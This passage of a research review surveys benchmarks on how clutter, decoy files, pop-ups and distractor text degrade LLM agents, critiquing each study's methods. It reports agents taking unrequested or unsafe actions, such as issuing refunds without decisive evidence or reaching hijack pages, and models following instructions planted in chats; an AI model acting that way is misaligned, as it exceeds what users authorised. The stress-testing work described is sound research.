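- They renamed the file and put a folder with its old name in its place. They also placed near-copies with small errors next to it, which the program never runs.
- They moved fixed values out of the code and into separate data files.

Then they gave eight models the original issues, using an agent that works only through shell commands.

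The average share of issues solved fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, while the average number of files opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6's share fell least, from 75.2% to 63.2%, and GPT-4.1's fell from 38.4% to 18.2%. These results don't isolate the effect of irrelevant files, because most of the additional files hold something the agent may need to understand the code, such as a value or the next link in a chain. A paired test of clutter would add irrelevant files and leave that information where it was, whereas this experiment spreads it over more places.

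The near-copies are an exception because the program never uses them. The researchers tested each of the three changes by itself and found that all three lowered success, but one of those changes combined the near-copies with the renaming, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the near-copies.

In a related exercise, the researchers removed the line that specifies which file the program loads, so the agent had to identify the right one among the lookalike copies. The eight models succeeded 28% of the time on average, with DeepSeek-V3.2 highest at 60%. Ordinary repositories include that line, so an agent can usually use it to find the right file.

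The copies also may not represent ordinary clutter, because the researchers deliberately put errors in them, such as a reversed condition. A forgotten backup in a real project would more often be an older version that once worked.

After the changes, agents built on GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 spent a larger part of each run looking around before their first edit, and a search was more likely to be followed by another search than by an edit. Li and colleagues call this "exploration drift". They then gave both models a general description of the changes, which warned that decoy files existed but didn't say which files were real. GPT-5's success rate at finding the right file rose from 36% to 61%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 60% to 85%. The warning about decoys may not account for all of the gain, because the description also explained the renaming and the folder with the old name.

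### Stale copies and duplicate records in office work

Office workspaces collect old versions and leftover drafts, and *DuMateBench* adds more of them. Its 200 tasks come from real user sessions on DuMate, a commercial agent platform. Some of the workspaces were already cluttered, and the normal condition keeps that clutter. The other conditions add distractors based on about 35%, 65% or 100% of the files in each workspace, up to three, six or ten files per task. These distractors include backups, historical versions, duplicated text, conflicting values and corrupted content.

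Five agent programs, all running Claude Opus 4.8, attempted the tasks. Scores are out of 100, with 30% from fixed checks, such as whether the right file exists, and 70% from another model's rating of the quality of the work. The table gives the average scores at the normal level and at the highest level of added noise.

| Agent program | Normal | High noise |
|---|---|---|
| DuMate | 85.5 | 83.8 |
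| Hermes | 81.8 | 61.7 |
| Claude Code | 81.4 | 62.9 |
| OpenCode | 79.8 | 69.4 |
| OpenClaw | 58.2 | 48.7 |

Four of the five programs lost between 9 and 20 points, a large effect compared with the other experiments on files. All five used the same model, so the software around it must account for much of the difference between a loss of 2 points and one of 20. It isn't obvious which feature of the software helps. DuMate worked longest in the normal condition, about 17 minutes per task against 8 for Claude Code, but OpenClaw was the fastest, at 5 minutes, and lost fewer points than Claude Code. DuMate's small loss may also overstate how well it handles irrelevant files, because the tasks came from its own users and its developers may have tuned it to this kind of work.

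The added noise also includes more than irrelevant files. A backup that no one needs is a benign distractor, but a copy of a spreadsheet with a different total is closer to false evidence, because an agent that reads it carefully may still have no easy way to know which total is right. The published scores combine both kinds of noise, so the 20-point drop can't all be attributed to irrelevant files. Testing unrelated files, harmless duplicates and conflicting copies separately would show how much each contributes.

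The distinction between clutter and misleading content also applies to the instruction files that many repositories keep to tell coding agents how to build and test the project. Agent software often loads such a file at the start, so the agent reads it whether or not it's relevant to the task. Notes about another part of the project are clutter, but outdated notes, such as a test command that no longer works, mislead the agent even if it reads nothing else.

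Workspace-Bench also tests agents in office-like workspaces, but it seems less suited to measuring distraction. According to *DuMateBench*, it emphasizes dependencies between files. Agents need the files that other files depend on, so a low score would suggest trouble combining information, much as in the altered repositories of Li and colleagues.

Business systems can also contain irrelevant records, and agents working in them can take actions that are hard to undo. *From Evidence to Action* tested agents on requests such as refunding a duplicate charge. Distractor records led the agents to make more calls for information when all the evidence was available. They also did so when the researchers withheld one decisive record, adding 1.0 to 1.2 calls per case. When that record is missing, the agent should not act, because it can't confirm, for example, that the refund is due.

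The extra records had no clear effect on that decision. When agents already had the relevant tool responses and no irrelevant records, those built on DeepSeek acted anyway in 18 of 43 cases, those built on GLM in 14 and those built on Qwen in 13. Adding irrelevant records changed each rate by an amount that chance could explain.

With 43 cases per agent, however, the test could have failed to detect an increase of several unjustified refunds caused by distractors. Supplying the relevant tool responses had cut the GLM agent's unsupported actions from 20 to 14, but even that 14-percentage-point difference had a confidence interval that included zero.

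## Do pop-ups, advertisements and other page content derail agents?

Pop-ups, advertisements and notifications can derail agents, especially those that work from screenshots. In a desktop test, one mild interruption per task reduced a small model's successes by about a tenth. In a harsher test, a mix of clutter, slow pages and broken controls reduced seven agents' successes by between 14% and 79%. Most models ignore a pop-up when they receive it as a few lines of text.

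An agent can leave an irrelevant file unopened, but it has less control over what it sees on a web page or in an app, because its observation usually includes everything on the screen.

### Screenshots and structured text

Agents that operate websites and apps observe them mainly as screenshots or structured text. Given a screenshot, the model responds with a place to click, often as a pair of coordinates. Structured text lists the page's elements, such as headings, buttons and text fields, with a label and an identifier for each, and the model responds with the identifier of the element to use. The list may come from the DOM (document object model), the tree of elements from which a browser draws the page, or from the accessibility tree, a simpler version that also serves screen readers for blind users.

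Suppose the agent from the dentist example has to reschedule on the clinic's website, and an advertisement for dental insurance covers the "Confirm" button. In a screenshot the button isn't visible. If the agent clicks where it expects the button to be, it hits the advertisement. It has to work out that something is in the way, find the cross that closes it and take another screenshot before it can continue. In structured text, the same page might look like this:

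```
[41] heading "Reschedule appointment"
[42] button "Thursday 14:00"
[43] dialog "Save 20% on dental insurance"
[44] button "Get a quote"
[45] button "Close"
[46] button "Confirm"
```

The advertisement has added three lines, and "Confirm" is still in the list with its own identifier. The agent can request a click on element 46 as if the advertisement weren't there.

Even with structured text, the browser may block a click if an advertisement covers the whole page, and the list of page elements may not show why nothing happened. Many agents combine structured text with screenshots, for example by drawing numbered labels on the screenshot and supplying the text of each labelled element.

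### Single screens in 2024

*Caution for the Environment* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this kind of distraction, assumed that the user, the agent and the website were all benign. It tested ten models on 1,198 screenshots. Each screenshot came with a goal, and the model had to choose one next action. The researchers labelled the possible actions in advance so they could classify each response as correct, distracted or invalid (an action the screen didn't offer).

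The screenshots covered four situations:

- In 662 of them, a pop-up covered the homepage of an online shop while the user wanted to browse. The correct action was to dismiss it.
- In 250, GPT-4 had written a fake result and the researchers had inserted it among real Google results.
- In 176, an invented product replaced one of a shop's recommendations.
- In 110, messages in a Discord chat gave instructions for an action that the user hadn't requested.

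GPT-4o did best overall, averaging about 74% correct and 9% distracted responses across the four situations. The study shows how often a model acts on a distractor when one is present. It had no screenshots without distractors, so it can't show how much distractors reduced success.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether models do better when they don't have to find the buttons themselves. They added a text list of the available actions to the screenshot, without marking which action was correct. The table shows how some of the models did on the pop-ups.

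| Model | Distracted, screenshot only (%) | Distracted, actions listed (%) | Correct, screenshot only (%) | Correct, actions listed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.5 | 26.0 | 86.6 | 73.0 |
| GPT-4v | 6.6 | 16.3 | 67.4 | 83.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.9 | 21.7 | 77.3 | 77.9 |
| GLM-4v | 59.1 | 57.5 | 4.5 | 11.3 |
| LLaVa-1.6 | 22.4 | 72.4 | 1.8 | 15.3 |

The list raised the distraction rate for nine of the ten models, and the researchers warn that text of this kind can increase the risk. But the share of correct responses also rose for eight of the ten. With the screenshot alone, LLaVa-1.6 gave invalid responses 76% of the time, so it rarely did anything. With a list, it could act, but it mostly acted on the pop-up. Many failures to act became wrong actions, which is worse if those actions have consequences, but this doesn't mean that the text made the model more distractible. GPT-4o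 is a clearer case of harm, because its share of correct responses fell by nearly 14 points.

For the invented products, however, the list lowered Claude's distraction rate from 21.6% to 14.2% and GPT-4o's from 8.0% to 5.7%. This may be because an agent can compare a product's name with what the user wants to buy, whereas the right response to a pop-up is to click a button such as "No thanks", which has no obvious connection to browsing a shop. Ma and colleagues give a similar explanation for why one remedy worked on chat but not on pop-ups. They trained a small Llama model to give priority to text marked as the user's goal. Its distraction rate fell from 61.8% to 53.6% on the chat screens but rose slightly, from 54.3% to 55.7%, on the pop-ups.

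The fake search results and products are lookalikes of the options around them. The strongest models rarely chose the fake search result: GPT-4o did so on 6 of 250 screens and Claude on 9. They chose the invented product more often, on 14 and 38 of 176 screens. These figures are hard to compare with the pop-up results because a model that clicked on products at random would sometimes hit the invented one, on a fifth of screens if each page had five products. GPT-4 also wrote the invented product to be appealing, so choosing it may have been reasonable given the options the agent could see.

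### The same kind of distraction as text

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, tested how models respond to pop-ups in the accessibility tree, a structured text description of the interface. They ran agents on existing web and desktop tests, stopped them at a chosen step, and saved everything the model had received so far. They then added advertisements, surveys or notifications to the tree and asked each model for its next action. A separate model, o4-mini, judged whether the action was faithful to the task, incomplete, or based on something false or irrelevant.

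Eleven of the thirteen models made the last kind of error in about 2% or fewer of the pop-up cases, and six of them never did. The exceptions were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 8.2%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 15.0%. Pop-ups were by far the easiest of the six difficulties in the benchmark. Across all six, the models' error rates were between 26% and 44%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the contrast with earlier screenshot studies to whether agents see the page as text or as an image, and the booking example fits that explanation. But the contrast is modest for the two models that appear in both studies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the pop-up in 11.9% of Ma's screenshots and made an error in 8.2% of the text cases. GPT-4o's rates were 6.5% and zero. Much of the larger contrast comes from weaker models that did badly with images in 2024. The pop-ups and tasks also differed between the studies, so a firm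 comparison would need to test the same pop-up in both forms.

The benchmark also never carries out the agent's action, so a pop-up can't intercept a click or use up a step, which may be most of the harm pop-ups do in practice. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger models are slightly more susceptible because they perceive more, but their evidence is two models from one company, while GPT-4o followed no pop-ups. The results are also uncertain because the judge, o4-mini, agreed with human annotators on only 76% of a sample covering all six difficulties.

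### Whole tasks on disturbed pages

Testing agents on whole tasks can show whether they recover after a pop-up. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of this kind in *RealGUINoise*, with 172 web tasks and 35 phone tasks. The web tasks use saved, working copies of pages from sites such as Google, Amazon, the BBC and YouTube, and the phone tasks use five open-source Android apps. They prepared a clean and a disturbed version of each task, using 42 kinds of disturbance, and checked that representative disturbed versions still worked.

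The study covered seven agent frameworks (the software around the model). Six ran on GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent attempted each task three times in each condition, with at most ten steps per attempt. A task counted as solved if any of the three attempts succeeded. GPT-5.5 also judged the attempts, and in a pilot it agreed with human judges on task success 94% of the time.

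Every agent solved fewer tasks on the disturbed pages. The table gives the scores for four of them.

| Agent | Clean (%) | Disturbed (%) | Drop (points) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Operating Computer | 85.6 | 71.4 | 14.2 | 16.6 |
| WebVoyager | 31.3 | 17.9 | 13.4 | 42.9 |
| Mobile-Agent-E (phone) | 40.0 | 25.7 | 14.3 | 35.8 |
| AppAgent (phone) | 40.0 | 8.6 | 31.4 | 78.6 |

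Across all seven agents, the relative drop ranged from 13.8%, for OpenManus, to 78.6%. These percentages exaggerate the differences between agents. Self-Operating Computer, WebVoyager and Mobile-Agent-E each lost about 14 points, but their relative drops ranged from 17% to 43% because they started from different scores.

The largest figure also comes from only 35 phone tasks. AppAgent's score fell from 14 solved tasks to 3, and chance is unlikely to explain this drop, however many tasks it gained (p is at most about 0.013 on McNemar's test). Mobile-Agent-E fell from 14 to 9, which could be chance, since the p-value would be 0.06 even if it lost five tasks and gained none.

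Counting the best of three attempts probably understates how much clutter harms reliability. Suppose an agent completes a task in 80% of attempts on a clean page and in 50% on a cluttered one. Its chance of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2% on the clean page and 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% on the cluttered one. The score drops by about 12 points, while the success rate for someone who runs the agent once drops by 30.

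The agents also took more actions that no one had asked for. Wu and colleagues listed unsafe actions and consequences for each task, such as reaching a page that reads "you are hijacked". Claude Computer Use avoided all of them in 98.6% of runs on clean pages and 78.6% on disturbed ones. For AppAgent, the share fell from 100% to 54.3%.

### Which of the 42 disturbances are clutter?

RealGUINoise tests agents on difficult interfaces in general, and many of its disturbances aren't benign distractors. The disturbances fall into roughly four groups, based on what they do to the page.

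| What changes | Examples | Clutter? |
|---|---|---|
| The page gains unneeded material | cookie banner, autoplaying video, embedded advertisement, full-screen promotion, incoming call | Yes |
| The page gains misleading material | fake search bar, deceptive video thumbnail | Partly; it imitates manipulative design |
| The page looks different | smaller text, low contrast, blur, inverted colours | No |
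| The page works badly | slow loading, a retry button that never succeeds, scrolling that jumps | No |

A slow page would delay an agent even if it contained nothing irrelevant, and small text makes the needed information harder to read, so neither measures distraction. The fake search bar resembles a real control, so it belongs with the lookalikes, but on an ordinary website the owner may have put it there to mislead visitors.

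Wu and colleagues sort the disturbances differently, by how they affect the agent. The relative drop was 16.0% for visual disturbances, 23.1% for behavioural ones (which change how controls respond), 26.7% for logical ones (which make content misleading or ambiguous) and 35.3% for temporal ones (which affect timing). None of these figures measures clutter alone. The visual group includes fonts and blur as well as cookie banners and promotions, and the temporal group includes slow loading as well as phone calls.

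Among individual disturbances, blurring the page had almost no effect on success. An embedded window of the kind websites use for advertisements eliminated all successes, as did incoming calls and drop-down notifications on the phone. But the 207 tasks were spread over 42 disturbances, or about five tasks each. The scores of the two phone agents imply that each had only six successes without disturbances on the tasks for calls, notifications and the on-screen keyboard combined. A 100% loss may therefore mean that an agent failed only two or three tasks it had otherwise completed. These results show that a phone call can stop an agent completely, but the exact rate is unreliable.

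The visual group gives some evidence on whether structured text protects an agent.

| Agent | What it observes | Relative drop, visual disturbances (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenManus | text returned by its tools | 6.2 |
| Claude Computer Use | screenshot | 6.6 |
| Self-Operating Computer | screenshot | 10.1 |
| Mobile-Agent-E | screenshot, recognised text and icons | 12.5 |
| WebVoyager | labelled screenshot, element text | 20.0 |
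| Browser-Use | screenshot, DOM | 41.4 |
| AppAgent | labelled screenshot, element list | 62.5 |

The agent that saw no images lost the least performance, which fits the idea that visual disturbances matter less to agents that read text. But the two agents that relied on screenshots alone lost only slightly more, and those that combined images with structured text lost more still. Wu and colleagues suggest that the element list and the visible page can stop matching, so the agent selects an element it can't use. They call these comparisons exploratory because the agents also differ in how they plan, act and recover. The phone percentages again come from small counts, with 12.5% and 62.5% corresponding to losses of one and five tasks out of eight.

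### Lost time and the ten-step limit

Even if a pop-up only adds a few steps, those steps can make the agent fail in a test with a step limit. If a task takes eight steps on a clean page and closing an advertisement takes three more, the agent fails under a limit of ten steps but succeeds under a limit of 15.

Wu and colleagues chose the step limit after people had completed a sample of the disturbed tasks within ten steps. That shows the tasks were possible, but people may find a tiny close button sooner than an agent does. The limit is also stricter for some agents, because a step is one round of the agent's own loop, and a round may contain several clicks in one framework but only one in another.

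The study's measure of changed behaviour gives a rough idea of how much longer the runs became. The Action Difference Rate (ADR) counts the edits needed to turn the steps of the clean run into those of the disturbed run:

ADR = (replaced steps + missing steps + extra steps) / steps in the clean run

If the clean run has five steps and the disturbed run has the same five plus one to close a banner, the ADR is 1/5, or 0.2. Turning one run into the other never takes more edits than the longer run has steps, so the ADR can exceed 1 only if the disturbed run is longer. Self-Operating Computer had an average ADR of 1.34, so its disturbed runs were on average at least a third longer, counting any shorter ones as unchanged. At that rate, a task that takes eight steps on a clean page would take nearly eleven.

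For pop-ups with very small close buttons, the average was 1.60 even among pairs of runs that both succeeded. So these agents completed the task but needed at least 60% more steps. With a limit of ten steps, they would fail any task that takes seven or more on a clean page. These figures are approximate because GPT-5.5 compared the runs and counted the edits.

The step limit probably doesn't explain every loss. AppAgent had the largest relative drop in solved tasks and the lowest average ADR, at 0.79. Wu and colleagues think it may have stopped early or made few attempts to recover. But in one of their detailed examples, a shopping task, a deceptive banner led the agent to another page, and it ran out of steps before it could finish. Counting how many failed runs reached the tenth step, or repeating them with a limit of 20, would separate the two kinds of failure.

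ADR is less useful as evidence that clutter makes agents behave erratically. It averaged 0.81 among pairs of runs that both succeeded, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a sign that agents deviate substantially even when they succeed. But two runs of the same agent on the same clean page can also differ. Bjarnason and colleagues found such differences between repeated runs on software repairs. Without the ADR between two clean runs, we can't tell how much of the 0.81 comes from the disturbance.

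Wu and colleagues also describe four narrower benchmarks. StressWeb (2026) compares clean and stressed versions of web tasks, with six kinds of disturbance. AgentHijack (2026) adds nine kinds of common fault to desktop tasks, and D-GARA (2025) introduces five kinds of anomaly on an Android phone. In all three, the agent acts on a live system and has to deal with the result. SMAN-Bench (2026) is the closest of the four to a test of clutter because it tests phone agents with pop-ups and advertisements, though it also includes ambiguous instructions. It uses recorded screens, so an agent can choose the wrong action but never has to recover from it.

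### A harmless second user on the desktop

*ENVS* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduces OSWorld-Noisy, a test in which agents can always recover from the interruptions. It uses 300 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work in programs such as LibreOffice, Thunderbird and the image editor GIMP, and leaves the tasks and their scoring programs unchanged. While the agent works, a script imitates the computer's background software or another person using the same computer.

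The researchers wrote 153 scripts. Forty-five imitate a person doing something else, such as typing notes or browsing folders. Another 99 produce notifications, update dialogs, permission requests and similar interruptions. The remaining nine interfere with the agent's own window as if by accident, such as by moving or partly covering it. The scripts never type or click in a window they didn't open, and they never touch a file that matters to the score. The agent can always recover with a few ordinary actions, such as pressing Escape or clicking on its own window.

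In the evaluation, each task was interrupted once by one of 24 scripts that the researchers had kept out of training. The interruption came at the same moment for every model and left enough of the 15 allowed steps to recover. The test therefore isolates the effect of clutter much better than RealGUINoise does, although a few scripts do more than add content, because they move or shrink the agent's window.

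The base model was UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model that operates a computer from screenshots. It solved 68 of the 300 tasks (22.7%) without interruptions and 61 (20.3%) with them, a relative drop of about 10%. A task counted as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded, which is even more lenient than the best of three.

The seven-task difference could be chance. The p-value is 0.016 if the model lost seven tasks and gained none, but 0.14 if it lost 12 and gained five. Most of the tasks were also uninformative because the model was too weak to solve them. Of the net loss of seven, six came from a group of 86 tasks that it was known to solve occasionally. On the other 214, it solved five in the clean condition and four with interruptions, so interruptions could hardly have lowered its score there.

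Zhou and colleagues also tested versions of the model that they had trained further, either on clean desktops or with interruptions. Their own method, ENVS, tries several actions from the same point in a task and trains the model on the runs that succeed. They compared it with ARPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model learns from its own attempts as training proceeds.

| Version | Tasks solved, clean | Tasks solved, interrupted |
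|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68 | 61 |
| ARPO, clean training | 80 | 71 |
| ARPO, training with interruptions | 67 | 65 |
| ENVS, clean training | 91 | 85 |
| ENVS, training with interruptions | 87 | 87 |

Four of the five versions solved two to nine fewer tasks when interrupted. These results are stronger evidence of a small real effect than the base model's result alone, although the versions share the same starting model and tasks.

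Training with interruptions brought little benefit. The ENVS version trained this way solved as many tasks with interruptions as without. Compared with the ENVS version trained on clean desktops, it solved only two more tasks with interruptions and four fewer without them. The ARPO version trained with interruptions did worse in both conditions than the one trained on clean desktops.

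## Why does irrelevant material hurt a model that can do the task without it?

The best-supported explanation is that irrelevant text competes with the text the task needs, because it does more harm when the two are similar. Longer input also seems to do some harm by itself, at least in some models. Models may also mistake irrelevant text for a request, or infer from surrounding material what they are allowed to do, but there is less evidence for this.

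Several causes can act in the same run, so a drop in success isn't enough to tell which are responsible. For each cause, the table lists one result that would support it and one that would count against it.

| Cause | Supporting result | Contrary result |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Blank filler does as much harm as real text of the same length | Blank filler does no harm |
| Competition from similar items | At a fixed length, harm grows with resemblance to the right item | Unrelated text does as much harm as similar text |
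| Text mistaken for an instruction | A request does more harm than a statement with the same content | The phrasing makes no difference |
| Limits inferred from what is present | One short item causes refusals, and a note on what is allowed ends them | The note makes no difference |

### Unrelated documents, old chats and plausible passages

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven models that reason in writing before they answer. They used 11 existing sets of questions and tasks, covering reasoning, customer service with tools, questions about documents, and what they call alignment (multiple-choice questions about social bias, self-awareness and survival instinct). Each of the 2,766 items had a clean version and three versions with a distractor placed before the question.

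- Random documents had nothing to do with the question.
- Random chats were other people's conversations with a chatbot.
- Hard negatives were plausible passages on the question's own subject that didn't help to answer it. For the document questions, these came with the original sets. For many of the others, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them, with instructions to make the problem harder without changing the correct answer.

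The table gives each model's average score.

| Model | Clean | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
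| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

Hard negatives did the most harm to every model, lowering the average by 30% to 81%. Random documents lowered it by 8% to 64%.

The 64% figure belongs to the small Llama model in the last row, and it exaggerates the typical loss. The averages are harmonic means, which give great weight to very low scores:

harmonic mean = 11 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₁₁)

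With random documents, the Llama model's score on retail customer service fell from 10.2 to 1.7. If that one score had stayed at 10.2, the harmonic mean would have fallen from 32.4 to 24.1, or 26%. The same effect inflates the 81% loss from hard negatives. The losses in the ordinary average of the 11 scores are still large, at 25% with random documents (from 48.5 to 36.2) and 45% with hard negatives.

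The harm also varied by task. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on questions that combine facts from several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics. On the multi-document questions, DeepSeek-R1's score fell more with random documents (70.0 to 41.0) than with hard negatives (70.0 to 63.3).

Lee, Jo and colleagues also claim that random text is enough to cause misalignment, but the low scores they cite as evidence come from the hard-negative condition. In that condition, scores on the social-bias questions fell from 94.0 to 60.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 93.0 to 33.7 for DeepSeek-R1. With random documents, the two models scored 90.0 and 87.0. Random documents did sharply lower some other scores in this group, such as gpt-oss-120b's on the survival-instinct questions, which fell from 84.7 to 49.5.

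### Length without content

Most of the added texts in this benchmark were longer than 12,000 tokens, so the comparison with the clean version can't separate the effect of length from the effect of content. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models and varied length more systematically. Chroma sells retrieval software, which keeps prompts short, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

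In Chroma's main experiment, a model had to find one sentence in a long text made of essays or research papers. The question and the sentence stayed the same while the length of the surrounding text increased in eight steps. Models did worse as the text grew, and the decline was steeper when the question and the sentence were less similar in meaning.

Chroma concludes that the size of the input was the main factor, but a longer text also contains more material that a model can confuse with the answer. Another of Chroma's comparisons found a difference that length can't explain. All 18 models did better when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, which kept its length and wording the same.

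*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) comes closer to testing length by itself. The study padded prompts for two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, with whitespace, which contains nothing to confuse with the answer. It reports that performance can still fall, wherever the evidence is placed relative to the question. Its broader results include exceptions, as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 scored perfectly on one task at every length, and Gemini's score on school arithmetic improved by 8.6% at 30,000 tokens. Some of the loss with whitespace may also occur because thousands of blank tokens are an unusual input.

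*Back to the Question* (2026) applied the same idea to models that answer questions about images. It replaced each distractor image with a black one of identical size, which kept the input equally long, and then calculated how much of the harm came from content:

content fraction = (loss with real images − loss with black images) / loss with real images

If real distractors lower a model's score by 10 points and black images lower it by 4, the content fraction is 60%. On three sets of questions, black images lowered scores substantially less than real ones did, so the content of the distractors mattered there as well as the added length.

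*MUDDLE* (2026) made a similar comparison by adding either documents on the same topic as the source or random documents of matching length. The same-topic documents lowered gpt-5-mini's score more, while the random ones left it close to its score with no distractors. The effect was small and varied between models, so the evidence is tentative. Together with the whitespace results, it suggests that length alone may harm some models and hardly affect others.

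Cutting a long prompt is a poor way to test the effect of length, because the cut may also remove text the task needs, and that loss could hide a benefit from removing distractors. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) therefore labels which parts of each prompt are needed, then shortens the same prompts in two ways, once by removing only irrelevant parts and once by cutting without regard to relevance.

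Position can matter as well as length, but its effect differs between tasks. Chroma placed its target sentence at 11 positions and found no notable difference. When the models had to copy a long run of repeated words containing one odd word, they placed the odd word correctly most often when it came near the start. Kate and colleagues found that several models chose the right tool more often when its definition came late in the list.

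### Competition from similar text

The experiments on skills support competition as an explanation, because similar skills lowered accuracy more than unrelated ones in lists of the same length. Lee, Jo and colleagues found a related pattern in text. They sorted distractors into five groups by similarity to the question, and as similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote more reasoning. Longer distractors alone did not make the models write more, which suggests that the extra reasoning went into checking whether similar text was relevant. The link with similarity is a correlation, and the most similar group probably contained many of the hard negatives, which were also meant to be difficult.

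They also mixed the three kinds of distractor while keeping the total length constant. Every mixture did more harm than any single kind, and mixtures containing hard negatives did more harm than the one without them. These results suggest that length isn't the whole explanation. Competition doesn't fully explain them either, since replacing some of the hard negatives with random text should have reduced the competition.

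Chroma tested competition with four handwritten sentences that resembled the correct one. The correct sentence gave the best writing tip the narrator had received from a college classmate, which was to write every week. One lookalike gave a tip from a college professor, and another gave the classmate's worst advice. A single lookalike lowered performance, four lowered it further, and the harm became more visible as the surrounding text grew. The effects of length and competition may therefore reinforce each other.

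In *MINTEVAL*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether distractors have to resemble the relevant text to hurt performance. They used lists of simple facts about who went where and who picked up what, followed by questions such as who last dropped the football. They inserted one, three or five sentences between the facts, either in the same plain style or taken from novels. The systems tested were a model that read everything, a system that first retrieved the passages most similar to the question, and an agent that kept its own notes.

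Accuracy generally fell as the number of inserted sentences rose. For the model that read everything and for the note-keeping agent, the style of the sentences made little difference, which counts against the explanation that similar material competes with the relevant facts. The retrieval system's accuracy fell most with sentences from novels, because it retrieved them more often. Sentences in the same style reduced accuracy more on questions about counts and earlier events than on questions about the latest state. That fits the competition explanation, because counting requires the model to check every similar fact.

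This was a mild test of competition because the inserted sentences seldom closely resembled a real fact, even when they were written in the same style. To protect the correct answers, the researchers had removed any that shared both subject and object with a real fact. Length is also an unlikely cause here, since the original lists averaged only about 300 tokens.

Another experiment with these facts used questions about the past, such as where Daniel was sixteen moves ago. The later facts about Daniel resemble the one that answers the question. Accuracy dropped sharply as more facts came between the right fact and the question, but adding a date and time to every fact and question prevented much of that drop, even though it made the text longer. The dates made the facts easier to tell apart, but they also saved the model from counting back sixteen moves, so the gain may not come only from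 reduced competition between similar facts.

### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers can study a model's internal workings by comparing successful runs with failed ones, which reveals correlations. They can also intervene by changing something inside the model and watching the output, which can show a cause.

Lee, Jo and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B simple arithmetic problems with irrelevant numbers added and measured its attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The model put much more attention on the irrelevant text when its answer was wrong than when it was right. The extra attention may have caused the errors, but this is only a correlation, and difficulty with a problem could also lead the model to put more attention on the irrelevant text.

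*The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) measured how irrelevant passages of 1 to 300 tokens change the score a model gives to the correct next word in a statement of fact. The drop in score levelled off at about 50 tokens, and longer passages mainly made the model repeat more of the irrelevant text. The drop was about the same whether the passage came before, in the middle of or after the statement. In each position, particular components late in the network attended to the irrelevant text.

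These results are evidence against length and position as explanations, at least for short prompts. The experiments changed the passage, but they show only that attention correlates with the damage. To test whether those components cause the damage, researchers would have to switch them off and check whether the correct word's score recovers.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, did intervene on a model's internal state. They gave the model two or three requests that needed the same tool, recorded its internal state just before it answered, and averaged those states into a "tool vector". To switch a call from tool A to tool B, they added a multiple of the difference between the two vectors:

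new state = old state + α × (vector of B − vector of A)

Across eight models, shifting the model's internal state by the difference between two tools switched its call to the chosen tool in 56% to 78% of tested pairs. Random shifts of the same size switched the call in at most 3 of 210 pairs. The internal difference between tools therefore helps determine which one the model calls.

The same vectors provide a correlational test of competition between tools. Models were more likely to call the wrong tool when a request was about equally close to two tools' vectors, meaning the gap between the two distances was small. In four models, the probability that a wrong call had a smaller gap than a right one was between 0.61 and 0.78, where 0.5 would mean no relationship. Each model made only 13 to 61 errors, so these figures are uncertain.

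Switching between `send_email` and `send_message` failed in every trial. Wu, Wang and colleagues attribute this to the tools' nearly parallel vectors, which would make them hard for the model to tell apart. But both names also start with "send", and the edit acts only on the first token the model writes, so that alone could explain the failure. A separate test with ten similar tools supports the vector explanation more clearly, because switching worked less often as the tools became more alike. None of these experiments added irrelevant material, so they show how similar tools could interfere with each other but don't measure how much harm this does.

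### Text mistaken for a request

A stray conversation or an old skill file contains requests and instructions unrelated to the current task. A model might follow them, or answer them instead of the user's question.

When Lee, Jo and colleagues placed random chats after the question, the model tended to answer the last message it had received, and performance fell more than in any other arrangement they tried. They therefore put all distractors before the question in the main experiment. In some cases, random chats still did much more harm than random documents. On retail customer service, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.8 with clean input, 70.4 with random documents and 40.0 with random chats.

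The old requests in the chats are a plausible reason for that gap, but the chats were also the longest distractors. Rewriting them as summaries of equal length, with no sentence addressed to the model, would separate the two explanations. Whitespace and black images contain no requests, so mistaking distractors for instructions can't explain the harm they do. That mistake better explains why some agents visibly do something extra, as many did in *No More, No Less* when they followed a distractor and also finished the main task.

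### Limits inferred from what is present

Paturi and colleagues provide the clearest support for this cause. The models they tested gave far fewer correct answers when one unneeded tool was available, and an added instruction restored most of the lost answers. However, two of the six models barely changed, so not every model infers such a limit.

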